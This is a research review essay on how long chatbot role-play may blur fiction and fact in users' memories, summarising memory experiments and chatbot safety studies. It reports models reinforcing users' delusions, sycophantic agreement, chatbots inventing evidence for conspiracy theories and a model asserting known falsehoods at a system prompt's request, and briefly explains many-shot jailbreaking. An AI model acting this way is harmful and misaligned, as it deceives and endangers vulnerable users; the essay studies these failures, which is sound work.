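In a 2001 study by Zaragoza and colleagues, an interviewer told participants that some of their invented answers about a film were correct, and just repeated others and said "OK". A week later, participants remembered the confirmed inventions as part of the film more often than the others, and with more confidence.

People who had objected to a question during the interview were normally less likely to accept their answer later, but confirmation from the interviewer also removed this effect. According to Riesthuis and colleagues, the effect of confirmation was still present after one to two months. They also describe a 2007 study by Hanba and Zaragoza in which people repeated confirmed inventions faster, with fewer doubts, and in the same form on a second occasion. A listener would probably take that fluency as a sign of honesty.

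In *Increasing false recognition rates with confirmatory feedback*, Frost, Lacroix and Sanborn (2004) asked whether confirmation creates a memory or only a belief. They showed students 15 minutes of the comedy *Clue* and then made 25 of them answer four questions with a false premise, such as how many guests it took to force open a locked door. In the film, the maid unlocks it. The interviewer confirmed two of each student's answers and gave a neutral reply to the other two.

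A week later, the students heard that the interviewer had made mistakes and had asked about events that weren't in the film. They then said whether they had seen each event. For every "yes", they chose "remember" if they could picture the event, or "know" if they believed they had seen it but couldn't picture it.

| Event in the question | Answered "yes" | Chose "remember" | Chose "know" |
|---|---|---|---|
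| False, answer confirmed | 53% | 15% | 38% |
| False, neutral reply | 38% | 17% | 21% |
| False, never asked about before | 19% | 5% | 13% |
| Really in the film | 70% | 34% | 36% |

Confirmation raised the "yes" answers by 15 points, and all of the increase was in "know" answers. So the students became more likely to believe that the event was in the film, but they didn't picture it any more vividly. Frost and colleagues conclude that confirmation mainly strengthens belief. If confirmation from a chatbot has the same effect, checking how vivid a memory feels, the basic test in Johnson and Raye's account, wouldn't expose an invention that the chatbot had confirmed.

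The study is small, and its two main comparisons only just reach the usual threshold for significance in a one-sided test but would miss it in a two-sided one. Frost and colleagues also tested students on the premise of each question, such as that the guests forced the door, rather than on the answer the student supplied, such as the number of guests. The students may never have noticed that the premise was false. Their error was therefore partly about something the interviewer had invented, to which they had added a detail. This is fairly close to co-writing with a chatbot, where the model introduces an attic and asks the user what is in it.

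A yes-or-no question describes the false event, so people only have to agree. In two experiments, Rich and colleagues instead asked participants to describe in their own words what they had witnessed a week earlier. Participants whose inventions the interviewer had confirmed mentioned more of them unprompted than those who had received a neutral reply. This held even in the second experiment, where participants received a specific warning about the misleading interview just before giving their accounts.

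### How strong is the effect?

Riesthuis and colleagues combined 12 studies of forced confabulation, with 1,387 participants in total. The average effect was 0.61 in standardised units, larger than the 0.41 difference in externalising errors between patients who hallucinate and those who don't. But results varied widely between studies, and the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.84 to 2.05, a range that includes a strong effect in the opposite direction.

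Much of this variation depends on what the studies compared. The effect was 1.12 in studies that compared events people had been forced to make up with events that were new to them at the final test. It was 0.32 in studies that compared people who had to guess with people who didn't, but the confidence interval ran from −0.06 to 0.70, so these studies don't clearly show an effect.

Riesthuis and colleagues suggest that the unanswerable questions themselves produce some of the false belief. Asking where a man was bleeding implies that he was bleeding, and in two of the studies people who had never been forced to guess still accepted events from earlier questions more often than new ones. If so, some apparent belief in one's own inventions comes from someone else's suggestion. A user who believes in the listening post may likewise have got the idea from how the chatbot worded a question, and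 would then have believed it without writing anything.

Role-play is voluntary, so a comparison with voluntary inventions is relevant too. In three of the studies, some participants could say "I don't know" but made up an answer anyway. They were more likely to repeat it later than people who had to answer, by a difference of 0.36. However, the voluntary group excluded everyone who had declined to answer, and those who remained may have believed their answer from the start. The result may therefore not apply to people who know they are inventing, such as a novelist who makes up a street.

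None of these experiments made the interview part of a story. Participants thought they were answering questions about a real film, even if they were guessing, and "that's right" meant that the film contained the event. A spymaster in a story who agrees that the post closed in 1961 confirms only that it closed in the story. The effect of confirmation may be much smaller if people keep that in mind, or it may persist if it depends on the sense that someone else agrees. Later experiments replaced the interviewer with a chatbot, but they also tested memory for a real event.

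### Acting inside a scene

Virtual reality lets people act in a scene rather than only read about it. *The human source memory system struggles to distinguish virtual reality and reality* (Rubo, Messerli and Munsch, 2021) tested how well 19 people could remember whether they had seen something in virtual reality or in real life. Participants sat at a table and looked at 30 animal figurines for five seconds each. In one type of block, half the animals were physical models and half were virtual copies seen through a headset. In other blocks, a computer monitor replaced one of these settings. After each block, participants saw a picture of each animal and said which of the two settings it had appeared in.

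Participants chose the wrong setting for 17% of animals when choosing between reality and the headset, and for 11% when choosing between reality and the monitor. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%. They confused the two artificial settings most often, choosing wrongly between the headset and the monitor for 26% of animals.

Participants made both kinds of error about equally often, taking 17.5% of headset animals for real ones and 15.8% of real animals for virtual ones. Discriminability (d′) works out at about 1.9 for the headset and 2.5 for the monitor, and the criterion (c) is close to zero for both. So people were somewhat worse at telling headset animals from real ones than at telling monitor animals from real ones, and they did not lean towards answering "real" when unsure.

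The participants knew where each animal was while they looked at it, so their errors came from forgetting the source. The University of Fribourg (2021), in a summary, describes the same problem for virtual reality in general. Users know at the time that the scene is artificial, but the distinction may blur afterwards. They may not notice this, since among the answers that participants were confident about, errors were most common for animals they had seen in the headset.

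Rubo and colleagues tested 19 people, fewer than planned, because the pandemic cut the testing short. The same 30 animals also returned in every block, often in a different setting, which must have made it harder to remember where each one had been last. But *Was it real or virtual* (2024), which tested 29 people with newer equipment, confirmed that people can confuse virtual and real memories. Its participants relied partly on flaws such as poor rendering to tell the two apart, and better graphics would remove those clues.

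The monitor is the closer comparison for a text chat, and it produced the fewest confusions with reality. Moving the animals around, by hand or with a controller or keys, made no difference. These results give no sign that taking part in a scene itself makes people confuse it with reality. Live role-players report that a character's emotions sometimes stay with them after a game, but this can occur without any confusion about what really happened.

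### From a few minutes to several weeks

These experiments were short. Participants watched film clips, imagined a window for a minute or looked at a plastic animal for five seconds, and the longest delay was about two months. Goff and Roediger's result suggests that repetition makes errors more likely. But someone who spends six weeks on a spy story also has many more chances to notice that it is a story than the participants did, who had hardly any practice with the material. It isn't clear which effect is stronger.

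The false claims were also minor. It didn't matter whether guests forced a door in *Clue*, so a quick judgement was good enough. A user about to resign because a character said the secret police were watching the office has good reason to check more carefully, and will also hear objections from colleagues and relatives. We can't estimate how often someone would reach the point of resigning over such a claim from a 15-point rise in wrong answers about a comedy.

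Readers can nearly always tell that a novel is fiction. In the reading experiments, they came to believe a claim about a capital city or adopted an opinion about psychiatric patients, but they didn't come to believe that the characters existed.

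## What does a chatbot change, compared with a novel or a game?

A novel has a cover, an author's name and a last page, and it can't answer practical questions, such as when tomorrow's ferry leaves. A tabletop role-playing game has no fixed text, but it happens on certain evenings with certain people, who talk about it afterwards as a game. A long chat has few of these markers that it is fiction. The chatbot can also lose track of what is fiction, because it bases each reply on what the user has just typed. A user's confusion can therefore affect what the chatbot writes next, while a novel's text stays the same.

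### What the user has to go on

Some of the cues in Johnson and Raye's account may work less well in a six-week spy story. The experiments used words, films and plastic animals, so the effects described below are predictions, some less certain than others.

Inventing something takes effort, and remembering that effort is a good sign that one made it up. A user who types "we go up to the attic" and gets back a brass dial, a stopped clock and pencil marks on the rafters has hardly worked. The memory would have plenty of detail and little trace of effort, much like a memory of a real attic. Users should therefore mistake the chatbot's details for fact more often than details they worked out themselves. But a novel's reader does even less work, so judged by effort alone, a chat is riskier than writing alone or improvising at a table, but no riskier than reading. Unlike a novel, a chatbot can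 also turn the user's own half-formed idea into three polished paragraphs. A user who later remembers the paragraphs better than the idea will probably credit the chatbot with both.

A chatbot probably weakens the cues of place and appearance most. People often know they read something in a newspaper because they remember the newspaper. In a chat, the spymaster's briefing, the ferry times and some advice about a difficult boss all appear in the same window, in the same typeface and often in the same confident prose. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) points out that models can write fluent, expert-sounding text whether or not they have reliable knowledge of a subject, and rarely signal where that knowledge ends.

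In the experiment with animal figurines, people mixed up what they had seen in a headset and on a monitor more than twice as often as what they had seen on a monitor and in real life. A chatbot's fiction and its factual answers are both text in the same window, so they are more alike than a headset and a monitor. People should therefore confuse them even more often, especially if they switch between story and fact every few minutes. Asking the factual questions in a separate chat should reduce the confusion.

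A novel can't respond to its reader. Players in a tabletop game accept each other's inventions, but they also stop to argue about the rules or order food. A chatbot may accept the user's inventions on every turn, partly because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter and build on whatever the user says. In the film experiments, hearing an interviewer say "that's right" made people more likely to believe in events that never happened.

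Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, propose that a chatbot's constant agreement can make a delusional belief feel like a shared reality. They present this as a hypothesis and draw partly on press reports. They are also writing about people who become psychotic, not people who write fiction. In role-play, agreement probably does little harm while it clearly stays inside the plot. It should do more harm if the chatbot stops speaking as the spymaster and says the user's idea is historically plausible.

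A chatbot user can put their own street, employer and sister-in-law into the plot. Historical novels also use real names and places, but novelists write for strangers. An invented claim about the sister-in-law's past could easily be true, so checking whether it is plausible won't reveal that it was invented. Meeting her will also remind the user of the story in an ordinary setting. Personal details may therefore make the fiction easier to mistake for fact. This prediction is less certain than the others, because people know their own office well enough to spot mistakes about it, and the two experiments that compared familiar with unfamiliar settings had conflicting results on whether familiarity protects readers.

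Stored memory could remind users of the story and also make them more likely to mistake parts of it for fact. Suppose a saved note brings the story's listening post into a chat about holiday plans. The user may later remember, correctly, that they read about it while planning the trip, and this could mislead them into thinking it was real. Mentions outside the role-play should therefore cause more errors than the same number of mentions inside it.

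Tong and colleagues discuss a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, in which Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, relies on a notebook the way other people rely on memory. This works only if Otto can trust what the notebook contains. Someone who relies on a chatbot in the same way, but also role-plays a spy story with it, is relying on a record that mixes fact with fiction.

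Speaking aloud adds sensory detail, which people normally associate with real events. A user who talks to the spymaster would remember an accent and perhaps a pause before the bad news. The user really heard these things, so the memory would be more vivid, although what the spymaster said would be no truer. Spoken role-play should therefore produce more mistakes than typed role-play. Garrison and colleagues' word-pair experiment offers a little support, since people judged sources less accurately for material they had heard than for material they had seen. But an app could also use the spymaster's voice only inside the story and another voice for ferry times, which would help the user tell them apart with a cue that plain text doesn't offer.

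A chatbot user may remember deciding that the listening post closed in 1961, whereas a novel's reader can't tell which details the author researched and which the author made up. The user has this advantage only for details they chose. For details the chatbot supplied, the user is worse off than the reader, because a novelist at least knows which parts are invented and can list them in an afterword.

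A saved transcript should help more than any of this, because the user can look up what was said instead of inferring it, which participants in memory experiments couldn't do. Scrolling back would show who first mentioned the attic, on what date, and what the user and the chatbot had agreed to write. However, someone who searches the chat for "listening post" will land in the middle of a scene, where both write as though it exists. A transcript also wouldn't show which of the chatbot's details are real history, and the user has to suspect a mistake before checking the transcript. A chat title such as "Trieste spy story" should help less, but the user doesn't have to suspect a mistake to see it.

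### Why a model can continue a story as if it were true

The user in Trieste can walk to the waterfront and look, but a chatbot without access to outside sources has only its training and the text in its context window. Nicholls and colleagues describe training as a baseline that this text can shift. The longer a conversation runs in one direction, the more strongly it shapes the chatbot's next replies.

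Suppose a user opens a chat with "let's write a spy story" and, four hundred messages later, asks whether any records of the listening post in the story survive. If the chatbot describes a box of files in Ljubljana, its reply would continue the story well but be false as history. The question doesn't make clear whether the user wants fiction or fact.

Larger context windows only partly help. The original ChatGPT could process about 3,000 words, so the opening sentence would have dropped out after a handful of exchanges. Some recent models can take in more than a million tokens, which keeps the opening sentence in the window but also everything the user and the model have built on it. Nicholls and colleagues compare the effect with many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker gets round a model's safety training by filling the window with examples of an unwanted behaviour. The more examples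 there are, the more likely the model is to produce another. Each turn of a spy story likewise adds an example of a conversation in which the listening post exists, even though the writer isn't attacking the model.

A model that says false things in character may still represent them internally as false. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) examines this in two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B, as they play historical figures. A model playing Darwin may assert that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a claim that nineteenth-century scientists accepted and modern ones reject. To see whether the role changed more than the model's statements, the team used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones.

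Role instructions and biographical examples changed what the models said but had little effect on the probe's scores for these outdated beliefs. Even after the larger model was trained further on 300 in-character answers per figure, the scores rose by only 0.05 on a scale where typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1. When challenged with "Are you sure?", the model defended the beliefs only 14% of the time.

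More intensive character training, which also rewards answers in the character's style over the model's usual ones, raised that figure to 62% and moved the beliefs by 0.12. A character that a service trains into its model might therefore be harder to talk out of its story than one described in a prompt.

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may respond to something close to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. The roles were also brief compared with weeks of co-writing. And the aether contradicts physics that the model learned in training, whereas the model may have learned nothing about an attic in Trieste, in which case the only evidence that the attic is fictional is in the chat.

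### Can a model tell its own words from the user's?

People have to remember who said what, but a model seems able to read it from the chat, which normally labels each turn as the user's or the model's. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether six open models could tell words they had produced from words they had been given. On some trials, a model received a pair of words and copied the second. On others, it received only the first word and had to supply the second. It then had to say whether the second word had come from outside or from itself.

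When asked immediately, every model recognised all of its own words. In another experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before they were asked about them in the same conversation. Without feedback, they averaged 76% correct for supplied words and 38% for their own, which they usually attributed to the user. Random guessing would give 50% for both.

Signal detection formulas separate the two problems. If a "hit" means correctly attributing a supplied word to the user, the pooled figures show that the models could barely tell the two sources apart (d′ of about 0.4) and leaned heavily towards "the user supplied it" (c of about −0.5). One version of Gemma 3 got every one of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 runs. Llama 3.3 70B did much better than the rest, with a d′ of about 2.0 in the shorter version of the task and 1.6 in the longer one.

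Telling the models whether each answer was right didn't generally improve their accuracy. Accuracy rose to 57% for their own words but fell to 57% for supplied words, and the smallest model began to give systematically reversed answers. After the delay, the models' stated confidence also didn't indicate whether they were right, so asking a chatbot how sure it is that the user came up with the listening post might not help.

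A chatbot with this bias would treat its own invention as information from the user. If the user also tended to credit outside sources, as Garrison and colleagues' participants did, the user would credit the chatbot with the listening post and the chatbot would credit the user. Each would then appear to confirm something that neither had checked. This is speculative for both the user and the chatbot, and healthy people in the multisite study had the opposite tendency.

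The six models were much weaker than the best available when Ranjan and colleagues published the study in July 2026, and stronger models may do much better. The team also left the context window at the software's default length, so a model would have lost the early words if a run outgrew it. A chatbot that correctly recognises the attic as its own idea must also treat it as fiction when the user asks about real history.

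### What happens when the user believes it?

Most of the relevant long-conversation tests involve users with delusions. These users haven't agreed to write a story, so the chatbot should question their premise rather than play along. This makes the tests an imperfect guide to ordinary role-play, where a chatbot that kept questioning the fiction would be useless. But they do test how a model responds when a user has begun to believe the story.

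In the study by Nicholls and colleagues, a researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. Over 116 turns, GPT-5.0 Instant joined in, took the name Anima and claimed it was becoming conscious. The team then gave five models this history as though each had written Anima's lines, and added a new message from Lee, such as one in which he considers stopping his psychiatric medication.

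Each model answered twelve such messages under three conditions, with no conversation history, with the first 50 turns, and with all 116 turns. It answered four more messages with the full history only. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting or extending the delusion, and for safe behaviour, such as questioning it or suggesting outside help.

| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Significant changes as the history grew |
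|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose and safety fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose and risk fell slightly |

GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full history, and Gemini's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok's increase was not quite statistically significant, but it had less room to get worse because it already scored 1.65 with no history.

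GPT-5.2's safety score instead rose with more history, from 1.71 with none to 2.71 after fifty turns. Without history, it sometimes treated Lee's claims as metaphor or philosophy. The fifty turns provided evidence that he was unwell. Nicholls and colleagues describe the difference between models as whether a model treats the conversation as "a worldview to inherit or as evidence to evaluate".

Gemini often tried to protect Lee while treating his delusion as true. With 50 turns of history, it urged him to keep taking his medication because this would protect his ability to record glitches in the simulation. The advice is sensible, but Lee would lose that reason to follow it as soon as he decided that Gemini had misunderstood the simulation. The same problem arises when a chatbot playing a spymaster tells an exhausted user to get some sleep before the next mission.

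Claude Opus 4.5 usually stopped, said that it was not Anima, admitted that it had helped to build the delusion and directed Lee to other people. But with the full history, a few of its replies treated the delusion as real again. In one, it assured Lee that "the ledger is real", meaning the log of evidence he had kept with Anima.

Grok's mistakes are the most relevant to role-play. In its reasoning, it sometimes noted that the user appeared to be role-playing, then continued without asking. When Lee described a malevolent entity in his mirror, Grok, with no conversation history, told him to drive an iron nail through the glass while reciting Psalm 91 backward. The reply would suit a horror story, but Lee's statement was sincere. Grok's error was the opposite of that of the user in Trieste, who takes fiction for fact. In both cases, the user and the chatbot have different ideas about whether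 the exchange is fiction, and neither checks.

The study used a single conversation, mostly with one reply per test. Its user was an actor, so the study could not measure changes in a user's beliefs. Repeating two of the tests five times each gave largely consistent replies, but different conversation histories could produce different results.

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) used far more conversations, but they were shorter and a model played the user. The model played 30 invented people based on published cases of delusions involving chatbots, and each person became increasingly distressed during 16-turn chats. In a matched set of chats, the same people had the same distress but no delusion.

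GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of turns, Llama 3.3 70B in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. When asked to rate the person's distress, every model, including the weaker ones, called it moderate in at least 88% of late turns, with or without a delusion. But OLMo-3-7B suggested some form of help in 66% of the late stages of chats where the person was distressed but not deluded, and in only 22% where the person was also deluded.

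Aquilina and colleagues suggest that each premise a model accepts adds to a "narrative debt" that makes it harder to object later. In the delusional chats, longer runs of accepted premises were associated with fewer safety interventions (a correlation of −0.44), while in the other chats they were associated with slightly more (+0.26). This fits the hypothesis, but a model that is bad at both challenging premises and offering help could produce the same pattern. If narrative debt exists, ordinary role-play would build it quickly, since people write a story together by accepting each other's premises.

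The team also tested several prompting methods on the four open models. Having a model summarise the conversation before each reply made it less likely to suggest help, possibly because the summary repeated the delusional content. Stored-memory systems similarly give a model notes on earlier conversations, so this result is a reason to test what happens when those notes come from a story.

Only one prompt significantly reduced confirmation of delusions specifically. It had the model judge whether the user was deluded and then draft guidance for its own reply. But some models were bad at making this judgment. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional turns, and Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 62% of the ordinary ones.

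### Newer models

Real cases are messier than Lee's. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm after using chatbots. It replayed up to 20 messages at a time to models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. Another model judged each new reply, using a method that had agreed with human annotators about 78% of the time.

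GPT-5.4 showed delusion-promoting behaviour in 15.6% of its replies, and the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20 did so in about 70%. The rate in the original chatbot replies was 86%, but the team had picked these passages because those replies were bad, so almost any new set would look better. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, showed the behaviour in 50% of its new ones. That is the fairer baseline for GPT-5.4, whose rate is still much lower.

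An extra 100 messages of history raised GPT-5.4's delusion-promoting behaviour by about 4 percentage points, even after Moore and colleagues accounted for how much of it the earlier replies already contained. In the study with Lee, by contrast, GPT-5.2 became safer with more history. The studies differed in their models, scoring and conversations. Lee's chat was designed to escalate until the problem was hard to miss, whereas real conversations may give less obvious warning. A model that does well with Lee's history may therefore not do well with a user whose preoccupation grows slowly over weeks.

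Moore and colleagues also read the reasoning of a large Qwen 3.5 model, which often justified harmful replies as creative writing or role-play. In a conversation about whether the AI was sentient, the reasoning was that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative" it was alive through the user's love. This reasoning correctly separated fact from fiction, but users often don't see it, so the distinction doesn't help them unless the reply also makes it.

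Developers have since released stronger models, along with system cards that describe how they tested them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports significant gains on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger isn't clear from any single message. A model would need similar judgement to notice that a user had gradually stopped treating a story as fiction, but a model that handles those conversations better may still miss this change.

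Training a model to agree less may also make it more discouraging. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but that excessively discouraging or dismissive replies had become slightly more common. Such a co-writer would confirm fewer of the user's inventions, but might be less fun to write with.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that the model follows system prompts (a developer's standing instructions, placed above a chat) more often than recent Claude models when they ask it to assert something it knows to be false and it judges the harm to be low. This finding is closer to the problem in Trieste than the card's mental-health tests on self-harm and disordered eating. Role-play services can use system prompts to set up their characters, and a false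 claim about a listening post that closed in 1961 would presumably count as low harm.

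## What have experiments on chatbot users found?

In experiments, people who worked with a chatbot forgot which ideas were their own, remembered details that the chatbot made up, and came to believe conspiracy theories that it argued for. But no published experiment appears to have tested what people remember or believe after a long fictional chat. The existing experiments either involved no agreed fiction or lasted one short session.

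### Who had the idea?

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, came closest to measuring mistakes about who produced an idea. Their 184 participants, in Britain and the United States, gave five ideas of one to three words for each of eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. They used a chatbot for half of the problems. They then wrote a sentence about each of the 40 ideas, again using the chatbot for half. When they used it, they had to paste in its words and could edit them only by deleting.

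About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with the chatbot, then answered the same question about the sentence itself.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence | Confidence about the idea (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
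| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85 |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80 |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% | 79 |

When the chatbot supplied an idea and the participant wrote the sentence, participants did worse than chance at identifying whose idea it was, usually claiming it as their own.

Zindulka and colleagues also report these results as odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. People who had done everything themselves were right about the idea 92.4% of the time, which gives odds of about 12.2 (92.4 ÷ 7.6). When the chatbot had the idea and the person wrote the sentence, the odds were 95% lower, at about 0.61, which means people were right 38% of the time (0.61 ÷ 1.61). When the person had the idea and the chatbot wrote the sentence, the odds were 86% lower, at about 1.7, which means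 people were right 63% of the time. The 95% drop in odds is therefore a drop of about 55 percentage points in correct answers, which is still a very large effect.

The test's design may partly explain these results. Participants saw only the sentence, so they could assume that whoever wrote it also had the idea. That assumption is right when the idea and the sentence came from the same source and wrong when they didn't, which roughly matches the pattern in the table. Zindulka and colleagues also suggest that ideas feel more like our own after we have developed them.

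A user who describes the chatbot's attic in their own words may therefore remember inventing it. This mistake is fairly safe, since people have good reason not to believe something they remember making up. Crediting the chatbot with their own hunch is riskier, because the hunch then seems to have independent support. Participants credited the chatbot with their own idea about 36% of the time when it had written the idea up, which supports the prediction that users will misattribute ideas that a chatbot expands into polished paragraphs.

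A correct answer can come from memory or a lucky guess, so the team fitted a model to separate the two. In this model, a person recognises a sentence from the first session with probability d. If they recognise it, they remember the source with probability s. If they don't remember the source, they guess, and answer "with AI" with probability β. The model also includes a probability f that they wrongly recognise a sentence they have never seen.

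For both ideas and sentences, d was 0.86 and f was 0.29. People remembered the source of a recognised idea with a probability of 0.39, compared with 0.62 for a sentence. When they had to guess, they answered "with AI" 43% of the time for ideas and 60% of the time for sentences. The probability that they correctly identified the source of a recognised chatbot idea was therefore 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.43, or about 65%, and about 40% of those correct answers were guesses.

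These guesses don't show a general externalising bias, since people leaned slightly towards themselves for ideas and towards the chatbot for sentences. The model uses the same probabilities for every idea, so it can't explain the 38% in the table. Someone who remembered nothing and guessed would still be right about a chatbot idea 43% of the time. Participants probably drew a wrong conclusion from the sentence as well as forgetting.

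Participants had little sense of when they were wrong. Their confidence was barely lower in the cases where they did worst. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence, they were slightly more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. At the end, they overestimated their overall accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

Participants also claimed to have worked on 39% of the unseen sentences about familiar problems. These sentences all contained a distinctive name, such as "AquaClean bio-magnetic kelp", which should have made them easy to reject. A user who has spent weeks on Trieste might similarly "remember" discussing a detail that never came up, although this experiment can't show how often.

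Readers often forget the source of a text even when they haven't helped to write it. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) tested 101 people and found that they poorly remembered whether a human or an AI had written what they read. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 58.5% of the readers who received a text labelled as coming from an AI later said it had come with no source.

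None of these experiments included fiction. A suggestion for reducing plastic waste isn't true or false the way a claim about a listening post is, so someone can forget who made it without believing anything false. Participants in *The AI Memory Gap* also produced everything in one session and couldn't look at the chat afterwards. A role-play user has a transcript, but it can run to hundreds of turns in which each side builds on what the other has just written. Mixed authorship, which was the hardest case in this experiment, is therefore normal in role-play.

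### Chatbots that add false details

In two other experiments, researchers had a chatbot give people false information about something they had just seen or read. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery. Some participants then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of these was about a camera near where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

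One group answered the questions in a written survey, and another answered a scripted chatbot. A third group answered a language-model chatbot instructed to agree with their answers and reinforce them. If someone answered yes to the question about the camera, this chatbot told them they were correct and added that the footage might show the robbers' vehicle. A control group went straight to the memory test. The table gives the average share of the five possible false memories that people in each group reported.

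| Before the memory test | Straight away | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4% is the average share of the five false details that people in that group reported (1.82 of five), not the share of people the chatbot misled. The scripted chatbot produced no reliably larger effect than the survey, so talking to a chatbot may make little difference in itself. The chatbot that agreed asked the same questions as the scripted one, but its rate of false memories was nearly ten percentage points higher. The increase could come from its agreement or from the way its replies repeated and embellished the false detail, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

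These false memories hadn't faded after a week, as Chan and colleagues emphasise, but the control group's errors nearly doubled in that time, so the gap between the two groups shrank from about 26 points to 16. People who had talked to the chatbot were also still more confident in their false memories than the control group was.

In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) replaced the video with an article and made the misinformation less obvious. Each of their 180 participants read about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. After a short unrelated task, they read an honest or a misleading summary, discussed the article with an honest or a misleading chatbot, or did neither. The misleading versions mixed false points with accurate ones. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting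 slight misinformation* that each of the five groups had 36 people, who then said whether each of 15 points had appeared in the article. Ten had, and the other five were misinformation.

People who had talked to the misleading chatbot accepted the most false points. They also recognised the fewest true ones, which suggests they were worse at telling true points from false ones, not just readier to say yes. Unlike the participants in the witness study, they were less confident in their memories. The misleading summary had a smaller effect, which Hedrih reports could have been due to chance.

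Talking to a chatbot about an event can also help people remember it. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, witnesses who first gave their account to an interviewing chatbot later reported fewer invented details than a control group, and did about as well as witnesses interviewed by a person.

These experiments measured whether people confused what a chatbot told them with what they had seen or read. Such confusion could leave someone with a false belief about a real event, as could a mistake about a story's status. However, the participants thought they were discussing a real robbery or a real article and had no particular reason to expect invented details, while someone who has asked for a spy story expects them in every turn. But a role-play chatbot can produce false details without malicious instructions, because the user wants it to invent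 them.

### Chatbots that argue for something false

People can remember that a claim came from a chatbot and still believe it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured belief in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model instructed to argue either for or against it, and rated their belief again.

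In the first experiment, the team used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief in the theory started at about 55 and rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it, and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. The standard GPT-4o had similar effects. One participant's confidence that the government uses chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the model invented evidence for it.

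The last experiment gave newer models explicit permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the theories, so belief fell by 14 points. Claude raised belief the most even though only 41% of its claims for the theories were false, about half the proportion for Grok or Gemini.

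A model can therefore persuade people of something false while mostly telling the truth. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief by 4.6 points, partly by presenting true facts without their context. In the first experiment, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations in favour of a theory raised belief by 10.7 points. These results are relevant to a spy story that mixes one invented listening post with dozens of correct details about Trieste, although the chatbot in the story isn't trying to convince anyone.

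A second conversation, in which a model rebutted the false claims, more than reversed the effect. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The person who had been 99% confident about the aircraft ended at 10%. But the correction came immediately and was much more thorough than a notice that a chat is fiction. This result doesn't show what would happen if a user had first spent two months building plans around the false belief.

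People who trusted AI more changed their minds more easily, in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to persuade. Chan and colleagues similarly found more false memories among people who weren't used to chatbots, but also among people familiar with AI technology in general. Regular role-players may therefore be less susceptible than these participants. But nobody assigned people to use AI regularly, and those who choose to may have been harder to persuade from the start.

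The participants also seem to have been more careful about what they told others. Arguing for a conspiracy theory had little effect on whether people would post in its favour on social media, even when it changed what they believed. In the Trieste example, the mistake is discovered only because the user tells a friend. If users are similarly cautious about repeating what a chatbot told them, some may come to believe things from their stories and never mention them to anyone who could correct them.

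### Writing a story about oneself

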